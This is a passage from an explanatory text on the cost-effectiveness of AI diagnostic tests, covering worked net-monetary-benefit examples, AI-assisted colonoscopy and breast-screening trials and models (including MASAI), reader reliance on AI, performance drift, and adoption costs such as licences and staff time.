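The service still looks like good value judged by the ratio, but the hospital loses more than half of the net monetary benefit at £25,000 per QALY, which falls from £308,250 to £140,250. This is because the software and the false alarms cost the same however few patients get treatment. The service would not be worth buying if the treatment rate fell below about 27%. The same calculation holds if only 60% of all ill people with a positive result get treatment, because the 400 whom the readers would have found without AI are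 the same in both options and cancel out.

Shinkins and colleagues recommend ways to make such assumptions visible and replace them with data where possible. They call their recommendations preliminary and drew them from the Australian guidelines and a single case study. Three of the five researchers work for Roche Diagnostics, which sells tests, but much of their advice would make it harder to show that a test is worth its price.

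They recommend that analysts first consider whether everyone will get a usable result. For example, bacteria can overgrow a urine sample that reaches the laboratory late, and someone then has to repeat the test or use another one. Repeat testing adds costs. Unusable results may also be more common in people who have the disease, in which case leaving them out of the model would bias its results. Analysts should also check whether results will arrive in time. If a result takes too long, doctors will decide or start treatment without it, and even an accurate test may then change very little.

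Doctors also have other information that may lead them to override a test result. If a patient with a negative test still looks ill, the doctor may order more tests, so a false negative does less harm than in a model where everyone with a negative result goes home. Overriding a true positive removes some of the test's benefit. The analyst can't tell from an accuracy study which effect is larger, and needs data from practice or, failing that, advice from clinicians.

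Data on misclassified patients are scarce because doctors rarely know at the time who they are. Two of the troponin models used American data from 1993, when care was very different, to estimate what happened to people sent home with an undetected heart attack. One of them also assumed that, after the first year, these people did as well as treated patients. Most of the models assumed that false positives caused no harm. Only the Dutch model included the risk of dying from an unnecessary procedure to open the arteries of the heart. Shinkins and colleagues recommend checking such assumptions with clinicians or real-world data, and varying them to see whether the result changes. In the three troponin models that varied patients' outcomes, the results changed greatly.

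Analysts also prefer evidence from patients who match the population being modelled, even if the sample is smaller. One troponin model used only 170 of a study's 2,092 participants because those 170 resembled its target patients. The smaller sample makes the estimate less precise, but an analyst can show that imprecision in a sensitivity analysis. If a precise estimate comes from the wrong population, readers can't tell from its precision that anything is wrong.

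Finally, Shinkins and colleagues advise against **surrogate outcomes**, measurements that stand in for health, such as tumour size in place of survival. Using a surrogate adds another assumption to the analysis, that improving the measurement improves health. They accept this only if there is robust evidence that a change in the surrogate brings a change in the final outcome.

### Cases that only the new test finds

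When a more sensitive test replaces an older one, it finds cases the older test missed. These are often smaller, earlier or milder than the rest, and some might never have caused any trouble. Evaluators call this a change in the **spectrum of disease**. Treatment trials mostly recruited patients diagnosed with older tests, so the average benefit in those trials may overstate the benefit for the new cases, or understate it if the new test catches a dangerous disease while it is still curable.

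Early detection makes survival after diagnosis look longer even when treatment does nothing, because survival is measured from an earlier date. If a patient dies at 70 either way, diagnosis at 65 gives five years of survival and diagnosis at 67 gives three. When a model applies survival after diagnosis from one group to another, its estimate of benefit can wrongly include this difference, known as lead time.

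**Overdiagnosis** is the detection of an abnormality that would never have harmed the patient. It is hard to spot in accuracy data because the abnormality is real and the study counts it as a true positive. Finding many such cases therefore raises a system's measured sensitivity. MSAC lists five signs of possible overdiagnosis: diagnoses could increase, they have increased, the additional cases are low-risk or cause no symptoms, some of these patients receive treatment, and the harms might outweigh the benefits.

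In the running example, the 40 extra cases might gain an average of only 0.25 QALYs each, for instance because half of them would never have become ill. The table combines this smaller gain with the lower treatment rate.

| Extra cases treated | QALYs gained per treated case | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | ICER | Net monetary benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | £187,000 | 19.81 | £9,440 | £308,250 |
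| 60% | 0.5 | £155,000 | 11.81 | £13,120 | £140,250 |
| 100% | 0.25 | £187,000 | 9.81 | £19,060 | £58,250 |
| 60% | 0.25 | £155,000 | 5.81 | £26,680 | −£9,750 |

Together, the two problems reverse the decision at £25,000 per QALY, though neither would do so alone. An analyst who varies one input at a time would miss this. The test's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row.

### AI in colonoscopy: the 2022 model

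AI-assisted colonoscopy shows how much can depend on a single link in the chain from test result to better health. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a flexible camera and removes any polyps, which are small growths. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer over many years. Computer-aided detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. Researchers usually judge the software by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

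In colonoscopy, unusually few patients are lost between result and treatment, because the endoscopist who sees a polyp can remove it within minutes. It is less certain whether removing the additional polyps found with AI prevents cancer.

Areia, Mori and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence for screening colonoscopy*, built a Markov model of 100,000 simulated Americans from age 50 to 100. In the main analysis, 60% took part in screening, with a colonoscopy every ten years until age 80. Endoscopists removed the polyps they found, and people with high-risk adenomas came back every three years until an examination was clear. In the model, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 40%, in line with a pooled 44% relative increase in six early trials. The software cost $19 per colonoscopy, assuming each system would be used for 1,000 procedures a year over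 five years.

With AI, cancers fell from 3,327 to 3,049 per 100,000 people and deaths from 1,227 to 1,142. Screening and its follow-up cost $77 more per person, but cancer care cost $134 less, for a net saving of $57. Areia and colleagues projected 7,194 fewer cancers, 2,089 fewer deaths and $290 million in savings each year across the United States.

None of the trials had measured cancers, so Areia and colleagues had to estimate cancers prevented from adenomas detected. Their model used a linear relationship, which they supported with a large observational study. In that study, each additional percentage point in an endoscopist's adenoma detection rate was associated with about 3% fewer cancers among that endoscopist's patients. But the study compared endoscopists with one another, and those who find more adenomas may also look more carefully in general and remove polyps more completely,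 habits that a doctor does not gain from software that marks polyps on a screen.

The model also assumed that AI increases the detection of high-risk and low-risk adenomas equally. When Areia and colleagues dropped this assumption, the saving shrank to $22 per person. They acknowledged that researchers still debate whether the benefit of a higher detection rate levels off above some point.

By a rough calculation, if the additional screening costs stay at $77, AI has to deliver at least 57% of the predicted reduction in cancer care costs to save money. It could fall short of that and still be good value, since a health system may be willing to pay to prevent cancer. But the main analysis did not calculate QALYs, so there is no cost per QALY to compare with a threshold. It also counts the cost of repeat colonoscopies but leaves out the worry and discomfort they cause.

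### What later trials, models and panels concluded

By late 2024, researchers had tested AI-assisted colonoscopy in 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a position statement by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), summarises the pooled results. AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, a relative increase of 21%, which is about half of what Areia and colleagues had assumed. The share of patients found to have advanced growths, which are the most likely to become cancer, rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. The share found to have harmless polyps rose from 28.8% to 34.0%. No trial had measured whether AI prevented cancers or deaths.

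Some newer trials found smaller gains or none:

- *Private practices.* In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ten endoscopists with more than ten years' experience examined 914 patients. They found adenomas in 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, a difference well within chance.
- *Endoscopists with high detection rates.* A trial of 1,373 people in the conference abstracts *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* had rates of 54.7% with AI and 53.9% without. AI did help endoscopists find more serrated lesions, another type of growth that can become cancer (9.0% of patients against 6.0%).
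- *High-risk patients in Taiwan.* Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found a significant increase only among patients with a positive stool test. It came from tiny adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up.

The gain may therefore depend on how good the endoscopist already is. It also differs by product. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pooled 48 trials, reports relative increases of 15% to 26% for the three systems with the strongest evidence. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* found that less experienced endoscopists detected more adenomas with AI, but its five trials showed no effect on advanced adenomas, and none measured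 later cancers.

The review *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 US model by Thiruvengadam and colleagues in which AI was cost-effective if it raised the adenoma detection rate from 26% to at least 30%. The pooled increase of eight percentage points is double the four points required, but the increase in private practices was only 1.6 points. Even a clinic that reaches 30% has to assume that the additional adenomas it finds would have affected patients' health.

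A newer simulation took a more cautious view of the benefits. Hassan, Repici and colleagues, in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, modelled screening in people aged 60 to 69 over ten years. Six of them had also worked on the 2022 model. They took the relationship between detection and cancer from a more recent cohort study and assumed that everyone took part. Bretthauer and colleagues report the results per 10,000 people:

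| | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People who need follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 more to 688 more) |

On the central estimates, about 58 more people enter follow-up for every cancer prevented. The additional follow-up is almost certain because it results directly from finding more adenomas, but the benefit may be zero. In the 2022 model, follow-up colonoscopies also increased during the first decade, but then fell enough that the lifetime total was lower than with screening without AI. A ten-year horizon leaves out that later fall and any cancers prevented after the tenth year. A lifetime horizon includes both, but relies on the assumed link for much longer.

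In 2025, three expert panels considered this evidence and reached different conclusions. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against AI, because its effect on preventing cancer was unclear. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, a guideline in *The BMJ* by Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, weakly recommended against routine use. The ESGE panel weakly recommended AI for screening and follow-up, by 13 votes to 6. The AGA and *BMJ* panels had collaborated on the evidence review (The Hospitalist, 2025), and the ESGE panel also used the *BMJ* group's evidence.

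The panels disagreed mainly about values. The ESGE majority gave more weight to the chance of avoiding cancer, and the minority to the burden of repeat colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis. Both sides based their votes on what they believed most well-informed patients would want. According to Bretthauer and colleagues, the *BMJ* panel found no relevant studies of patients' preferences and had to infer them, and the ESGE panel did the same.

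All five of MSAC's signs of overdiagnosis are present here. Endoscopists find and remove more adenomas with AI, most of the additional ones are small, and experts disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Shinkins and colleagues call for an end-to-end study in this situation, but it would have to be enormous. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 82 to 71 cancers per 10,000 people would need about 98,000 people in each group and ten years of follow-up. If the trial counted only cancers diagnosed after the colonoscopy, which the newer simulation estimates at 34 per 10,000 without AI and 23 with it, it would need about 37,000 people in each group. That is still more than twice as many people as took part in all 44 trials combined. The AGA plans to update its guideline within one to two years, long before such a trial could produce results.

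## What changes when the test is an AI system?

The colonoscopy models represented the software with one number, the rise in the adenoma detection rate, although the actual rise depends on the product and the endoscopist. An analyst evaluating an AI system therefore has to specify what the software does, who works with it and which version they use, because each of these can change the accuracy that goes into the model.

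### The role in the pathway

The same software can do different jobs, and each job has its own comparator.

| Role | What the software does | Comparator | What the analyst has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Sorts cases, so that some get a quicker or lighter review | The present review of every case | Disease missed in the lighter review, and changes in waiting times |
| Second reader | Replaces one of two human readers | Two human readers | Accuracy after the reader and the AI have settled their disagreements |
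| Concurrent aid | Marks suspicious areas while a clinician reads | The same clinicians without the marks | Accuracy and reading time of clinicians who use it |
| Autonomous decision | Decides without a human reader | Whoever decides now | Accuracy of the software in routine use, including cases it cannot read |

In a clinic without a specialist, the comparator for autonomous AI may be referral to a distant hospital, or no test at all.

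Real services combine these roles. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), reported by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, software sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, used AI as an independent third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and a mammogram with a high enough risk score went to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had flagged it. Detection rates from the two studies therefore reflect different reading conditions, because only the MASAI radiologists knew what the AI had found.

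The Swedish mammography model shows how much the results depend on the role given to the same software. Transpara gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. In the main analysis, two radiologists read mammograms with scores of 8 to 10 and one radiologist read the rest, which gained 10.8 QALYs per 1,000 women. Lyth and colleagues also modelled a single radiologist for every mammogram, as some vendors recommend, and the gain fell to 8.8 QALYs. With no radiologist for scores up to 7 and one for the rest, it fell to 5.2. Per 1,000 women, that last arrangement makes screening about €29,900 cheaper than the main one but loses 5.6 QALYs, so it saves only about €5,300 for each QALY lost, before any change in the cost of cancer care.

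Papers can be vague about the AI's role. In its methods, *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a strategy in which AI alone determines the result, and it leaves out all radiologist fees. In its results, the same strategy includes arbitration by a radiologist. Arbitration would cost money and would probably remove some false alarms, so the two descriptions need different inputs.

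### The accuracy of clinician and AI together

Unless the AI decides alone, the economic model needs data on how accurate clinicians are when they use the AI. Developers more often have data on the software's accuracy by itself on stored images, which is a weak substitute.

AI diagnostics are hard to evaluate partly because the results can depend on how they are compared with humans. In a reader study, radiologists interpret a set of stored images, usually with far more disease than they see at work, and no patient's care depends on their answers. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies in which AI clearly outperformed radiologists in reader studies of mammography. The area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.87 for AI and 0.81 for humans. When researchers compared AI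 with the original readings of consecutive women in screening programmes, the two performed about equally well.

The other difficulty is that clinicians do not always adopt a better answer when they see one. Goh and colleagues describe a study in which 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms with and without AI. The AI alone scored 0.93. Consultants scored 0.90 with or without its help, while senior residents improved markedly with it, reaching 0.88. An analyst who modelled consultants using the AI's own accuracy would credit the software with a gain that these consultants did not get.

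A model can represent clinicians' reactions explicitly. Let *a* be the AI's own sensitivity, *p* the share of its correct flags that clinicians act on, and *q* the share of its missed cases that they find themselves. Then:

joint sensitivity = a · p + (1 − a) · q

The same formula gives the joint false positive rate if *a*, *p* and *q* refer to healthy people. In the running example, suppose the AI alone has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Readers act on 95% of its correct flags and find a quarter of the cases it misses, which gives the 88% sensitivity used so far. They also accept half of its false flags and wrongly flag 2.5% of the healthy people it clears, which gives the 88% specificity.

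Readers can depart from this behaviour in two ways. After too many false alarms, they may ignore some alerts, acting on only 90% of the correct flags and 45% of the false ones. Or they may rely on the software so heavily that they copy its answer every time, which makes their accuracy the same as the AI's.

| Readers' behaviour | Sensitivity | Specificity | Net monetary benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
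| As in the running example | 88% | 88% | £308,250 |
| Ignore more alerts | 83.5% | 89% | £102,875 |
| Always copy the AI | 90% | 80% | £166,250 |

The software is identical in all three rows. Readers who always follow it find the most disease, but they raise 1,900 false alarms instead of 1,140, and the service loses almost half its value. An analyst who uses stand-alone accuracy in the economic model also gets the result in the last row, because this assumes that readers never disagree with the software.

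Trials can limit over-reliance by controlling when readers see the AI's marks. In the French mammography study, second readers who could see the first reader's marks missed most of the cancers that the first reader had missed. MASAI's radiologists saw the AI's risk score from the start, but Hernström and colleagues hid its marks and told readers to turn them on only at the end of each reading. A hospital that shows the marks straight away is using a different intervention and may get different results. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the team is now running the same software on the control group's mammograms. Comparing the groups at each level of AI risk should show whether radiologists using the AI miss fewer cancers in high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

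Some images never get an AI reading. In MASAI, the software failed on 342 of 53,052 examinations, or 0.6%. Those women had ordinary double reading, and the researchers still counted them in the AI group, which is also the right approach for an economic model. If the software failed on 5% of scans in the running example and the hospital still paid the fee, the net monetary benefit would fall by about £18,000, assuming disease was no more common in those scans. Failures matter more for autonomous AI because, with no reader on hand, each one means a referral or a second visit.

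### A product that keeps changing

A **locked** system gives the same output for the same image until the manufacturer replaces it. An **adaptive** system keeps learning from new data while in use. An accuracy study therefore measures how one version of a locked system performs, or how an adaptive system performs during one period.

Even a locked system can lose accuracy when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to see different patients, because images that differ from the training data are harder for the software to classify. This is called **performance drift**. Drift can also change costs without reducing accuracy. Transpara's makers calibrate it so that about a tenth of mammograms receive each score. If a new machine caused 15% to receive the top score, a programme that double-reads those mammograms would need about 500 more readings per 10,000 women.

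Trials are also slow, so an AI product may be updated before its trial results are published. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, using Transpara version 1.7.0, and its main result came out in January 2026. A hospital that buys Transpara now may well get a later version than the one tested. *Suitability of the Current Health Technology Assessment* (Farah, Borget and colleagues, 2024) lists the pace of technical change among the practical obstacles to assessing AI devices.

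Regulators now allow some updates without a new review. Under a 2022 US law, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a device. The plan sets out the intended updates, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects they may have. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. The European Union's 2024 AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn. If the provider specified a change in advance and the original assessment covered it, the change does not require a new assessment. A device can therefore remain legally on sale while the accuracy figures in its economic evaluation go out of date.

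Modellers can address this by letting accuracy vary with time. In the simplest version, sensitivity in year *t* is the starting value minus a fixed loss for each year since the last update. Suppose the hospital in the running example scans 10,000 people a year for five years, and sensitivity with AI falls by two percentage points a year while specificity stays at 88%.

| Year | Sensitivity with AI | Extra cases found | Net monetary benefit |
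|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 40 | £308,250 |
| 2 | 86% | 30 | £203,250 |
| 3 | 84% | 20 | £98,250 |
| 4 | 82% | 10 | −£6,750 |
| 5 | 80% | 0 | −£111,750 |
| Total | | 100 | £491,250 |

With constant accuracy, the undiscounted total would be £1,541,250, more than three times the undiscounted total with declining accuracy. If the hospital stopped using the software after the third year, the total would be £609,750. If updates restored sensitivity to 88% at the start of years three and five, it would be £1,331,250. Monitoring and updating the software would therefore be worth up to £168,000 a year compared with continuing to use it without either.

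That figure assumes that someone notices the decline. Only about 500 of the people scanned each year have the disease, so chance alone could easily move measured sensitivity by two points from one year to the next, and the hospital does not learn about many missed cases until later. A single hospital would probably take several years to detect this drift, though pooling data across hospitals would be quicker. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, reviewed 275 publications and found little attention to monitoring after deployment. Only 13 of them measured effects on workflow.

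### Language models as diagnostic tests

Software that reads mammograms has one task and one kind of input, but a doctor can give a general-purpose language model any description of a patient and ask it anything. The test therefore consists of the model version, the wording of the request, the information the doctor enters and the doctor's reading of the reply. A change in any of these can alter the test's accuracy.

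The analyst also has to decide what counts as a positive result. When a model lists five possible diagnoses, its sensitivity will be much higher if the right disease can appear anywhere in the list than if it has to come first. The longer list may also lead the doctor to order more tests, so an analysis that accepts any position in the list should include the cost of following up the other four diagnoses. Since the model can give different replies to the same question, an accuracy study should put each case to it several times.

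The review *Augmentation or erosion?* separates perceptual tasks, such as spotting a lesion in an image, from open-ended reasoning, in which a clinician turns unstructured information into possible diagnoses and a plan. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in two perceptual tasks, breast screening and colonoscopy. Economic evidence is even more limited. Xu and colleagues' review covers publications up to April 2026 and was open to studies of language models, but only four of its 275 publications were formal economic evaluations of any kind of AI. The researchers used automatic filters to select those 275 from more than 27,000 records, so the count is a poor guide to how many evaluations exist, but it does suggest that they are scarce.

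Prices and versions change so quickly that a cost per QALY for one model may be out of date by the time it is published. The minimum accuracy at which any model would be worth using stays relevant for longer. In the running example, with specificity at 88% and a fee of £5 a scan, the service breaks even at about 10.6 extra cases per 10,000 scans, which is a sensitivity of 82.1%. If a general-purpose model did the same job for £1 a scan, the minimum would be 81.4%. The 80% price cut barely changes the minimum because false alarms account for most of the cost that the extra cases must offset. A hospital could test each new version against such a minimum before switching.

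Staff time may also cost more than the model. Lyth and colleagues value a radiologist's time at €79 an hour, so spending two minutes checking a reply costs €2.63, compared with €1.90 per examination for the mammography software licence.

### How far AI needs its own methods

*Assessing the Economic Value of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix, Veenstra and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rubric that distinguishes three uses of AI and matches the evaluation to each.

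AI may create new clinical possibilities, and the blood test that predicts decline in kidney disease is arguably an example. Such systems can improve outcomes, but Hendrix and colleagues expect difficulties with regulation and with collecting evidence. Often no existing test does the same thing, so the analyst cannot reuse the later steps of the pathway from an older evaluation and needs evidence on how doctors will act on a new kind of result.

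AI may extend expertise to clinicians or places that lack it, as with the residents in Singapore. This can reduce disparities and lower costs, but it may lead to overuse. When a test becomes easy to get, more people at low risk get tested, so a larger share of positive results are false. An evaluation of this use should therefore model the people who will get tested once the test is widely available, because they may be healthier than the participants in the accuracy study.

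AI may also automate work that clinicians do now, which can raise productivity but risks eroding their skills. If the readers in the running example became less accurate at reading scans without AI, they would be more likely to miss cases on scans that the software failed to read, and going back to the old service would no longer restore the old results.

Arguably, none of this is unique to AI. Ultrasound results depend on the operator, surgeons take time to learn a new implant, and laboratories change their equipment. Human readers also vary, and Goh and colleagues cite evidence that detection rates can differ twofold between general and specialist radiologists.

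A survey of 46 mostly European experts gives this view some support. Di Bidino, Daugbjerg and colleagues (2024), in *Health technology assessment framework for artificial intelligence-based technologies*, asked them which of 65 topics were critical in an assessment of AI. At least 70% of the panel considered 14 of the 20 AI-related topics critical, but the panel also endorsed about three quarters of the topics that assessors already use for other technologies. Most of the ten highest-rated topics, such as patient safety and the balance of benefit and harm, apply to any test. The study started from the premise that AI needs a special framework, so it does not test the objection neutrally. Oddly, the panel did not reach agreement that changes in patient management were critical, although a diagnostic test can do little good without them.

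Economic evaluation of AI diagnostics mostly does not require new methods. Decision trees, Markov models and sensitivity analyses can handle them with a few more inputs. But assuming constant accuracy is riskier for AI than for most tests, because a software update can reach every hospital overnight and shift all their readings in the same direction. Human readers change gradually, and their errors partly cancel out across a department.

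### Breast screening: the MASAI trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace some of this reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

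In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms with risk scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software flagged the 1% with the highest risk, and radiologists were told to recall the women concerned unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The results therefore depend on that instruction as well as the software. Sixteen radiologists read the mammograms, each rolling a die before a session to decide which group's to read.

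Hernström and colleagues reported cancer detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
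| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no clear increase in false alarms. The increase in detection is well beyond what chance would explain, which was not yet true of the interim figures that Lyth and colleagues used.

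The result for interval cancers is weaker than some coverage implied. Allegretto reported a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. It was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did so.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. So radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of the gap of 65. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, about two years later, and others may never have caused harm. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, mainly small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest grade of in situ cancer (abnormal cells that have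 not invaded surrounding tissue) did not increase. Lång's team plans to study the next screening round, which should help to separate early detection from overdiagnosis.

According to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, the trial tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. A later section discusses whether such results hold elsewhere.

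### Economic models of AI in breast screening

MASAI's own cost-effectiveness analyses are still under way, so the main economic evidence comes from other researchers' models. The trial's final results undermine a central assumption of the Swedish model by Lyth and colleagues, that every additional cancer found with AI would otherwise have appeared between screening rounds. In their model, AI roughly halves the risk of an interval cancer, from 0.15% to 0.08% a year in women aged 55 to 74, but MASAI's confidence interval rules out a reduction that large.

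In the model, AI screening prevents about one interval cancer per 1,000 women screened, compared with the trial's central estimate of 0.21. If savings on cancer care shrank in proportion, they would fall from about €59,900 to about €12,600 per 1,000 women. This rough figure excludes the cost of treating cancers that would never have caused harm and any benefit from finding next-round cancers early. The model also combines MASAI's detection rates with a different workflow, in which two radiologists read the top 30% of mammograms, compared with the top 10% in the trial.

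*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) used accuracy data from ScreenTrustCAD to compare three roles for AI in the UK programme. The simulation follows women from their first invitation at age 50.

| Compared with two human readers | Extra QALYs per woman | Extra cost per woman | Net monetary benefit at £20,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader plus AI | 0.00019 | −£31 | £35 |
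| Two readers plus AI | 0.00023 | £73 | −£68 |
| AI alone | 0.00009 | −£160 | £161 |

The health gain is tiny, at 0.00009 QALYs, or about 47 minutes of full health. Nearly all the value of replacing readers comes from saving their time, which Hill and Roadevin put at £25.11 per reading, compared with £5.91 for the AI, including running costs. *Cost-Effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms*, a consultancy's model of the English programme, uses £4.83 per human reading. At that figure, Hill and Roadevin's AI would cost more than the reader it replaces. The next section discusses whether saving reading time actually saves money.

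Hill and Roadevin report a 100% probability that AI alone is the most cost-effective option, although their interval for its effect on health runs from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs to a gain of 0.00094. Even the largest loss is worth only about £15 at their threshold, far less than the saving. The probability does not account for doubts about the inputs. Radiologists read every mammogram in ScreenTrustCAD, so the study did not test a service in which AI works alone. Hill and Roadevin used the licence price of a different product and assumed that AI does not change the rate of overdiagnosis. They also did not model changes in accuracy over time, noting only that an improvement would make AI better value.

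In Goh and colleagues' evaluation in Singapore, using AI alone instead of double reading raised total costs by 1.35 million Singapore dollars (SGD) among 10,000 women and increased false positives from 1,761 to 4,097. They took the accuracy of AI alone from earlier validation studies, with a specificity of 89.3% against 95.4% for double reading. AI with one radiologist had a specificity of 96.8%, saved about SGD 316,000 and gained 15.9 QALYs. Specificity influenced the results more than any other input, but the figure for AI alone is a stand-alone estimate, and such estimates often fail to match routine use.

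Goh and colleagues call AI with one radiologist the most cost-effective strategy, but by the usual decision rule their figures support AI alone. It gains about 56 more QALYs than AI with one radiologist, at roughly SGD 29,700 each, well below their threshold of SGD 50,000. Although ranking the two AI strategies requires comparing them with each other, they compared each strategy only with double reading.

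In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI adds a cost without replacing a second reader. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* modelled adding AI to three-dimensional mammography. Per 1,000 women, AI added 3.09 QALYs and $936,430 in costs, or about $303,000 per QALY. It also increased diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never become invasive, by 21%, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds AI not cost-effective for breast cancer screening*.

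The British EDITH trial should provide much more evidence on AI in the NHS programme. It began recruiting in late 2026 and is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

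## Which costs and benefits should be counted?

In the British breast-screening model, AI was good value mainly because it cost less than the radiologists' time it replaced. That comparison involves only two prices, but a hospital that adopts an AI test takes on several other costs, most of which are not on the supplier's invoice.

### What an AI test costs

| Cost | What it covers | Fixed or per scan |
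|---|---|---|
| Licence or fee | Use of the software, often with hosting and technical support | Either |
| Integration | Links to the hospital's image archive and reporting system, extra hardware, data storage | Mostly fixed |
| Training and approval | Staff time away from reading scans, safety and data-protection paperwork | Mostly fixed |
| Monitoring | Analysts who track accuracy, failures and delays | Mostly fixed |
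| Updates | Checks on each new version, and retraining if it behaves differently | Fixed for each update |
| Follow-up | Further scans, biopsies and clinic visits after a positive result | Per scan |

The table omits the scan because the patient would usually have had it anyway, so its cost is the same with and without AI. It also omits the developer's spending on building the software, because the price already covers that spending and including both would count it twice.

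The time staff spend introducing AI is a cost that is easy to overlook. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, studied how NHS trusts, which run hospitals in England, prepared to use AI on chest scans. They found no extra funding for training, although clinicians had to stop reporting scans to attend it. Some hospitals relied on "superusers", who learned the software early and taught their colleagues without protected time. Existing staff also did the approval paperwork. An economic evaluation should value these hours even though they produce no bill, because they were taken from other work.

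Fewer than half of 31 economic studies of AI in radiology counted the cost of adopting the tool, according to a review described in AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point*.

Follow-up can cost more than the software, as in the running example, where false alarms cost an extra £57,000 and the software £50,000. AI may also pick up abnormalities that nobody was looking for. *Complementary Diagnostics*, a literature review (Zamora, Mestre-Ferrandiz and colleagues, 2016), cites evidence that such findings and the care that follows can affect more than half of patients who have abdominal scans. Some of these findings help patients and others lead only to more tests, so an analyst who counts the benefits must also count the tests.

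### Spreading fixed costs over scans

The running example has a fee of £5 a scan. If the supplier instead charged a flat £50,000 a year, a hospital doing 10,000 scans a year would pay the same as before, but one doing 1,000 would pay £50,000 instead of £5,000. The smaller hospital would also spend £8,000 on treatment and £5,700 on false alarms, for a total of £63,700. For 1.981 QALYs, that is about £32,160 per QALY.

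| Scans a year | Licence cost per scan | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | ICER | Net monetary benefit at £25,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £5 | £187,000 | 19.81 | £9,440 | £308,250 |
| 5,000 | £10 | £118,500 | 9.905 | £11,960 | £129,125 |
| 2,000 | £25 | £77,400 | 3.962 | £19,540 | £21,650 |
| 1,000 | £50 | £63,700 | 1.981 | £32,160 | −£14,175 |

Each scan produces a net benefit of about £35.80 before the licence cost is subtracted, so the hospital needs about 1,400 scans a year to cover the £50,000 licence. The software is equally accurate in every row. Van der Pol and colleagues warn that a fixed price per test can hide such economies of scale, and they recommend varying the volume in a sensitivity analysis.

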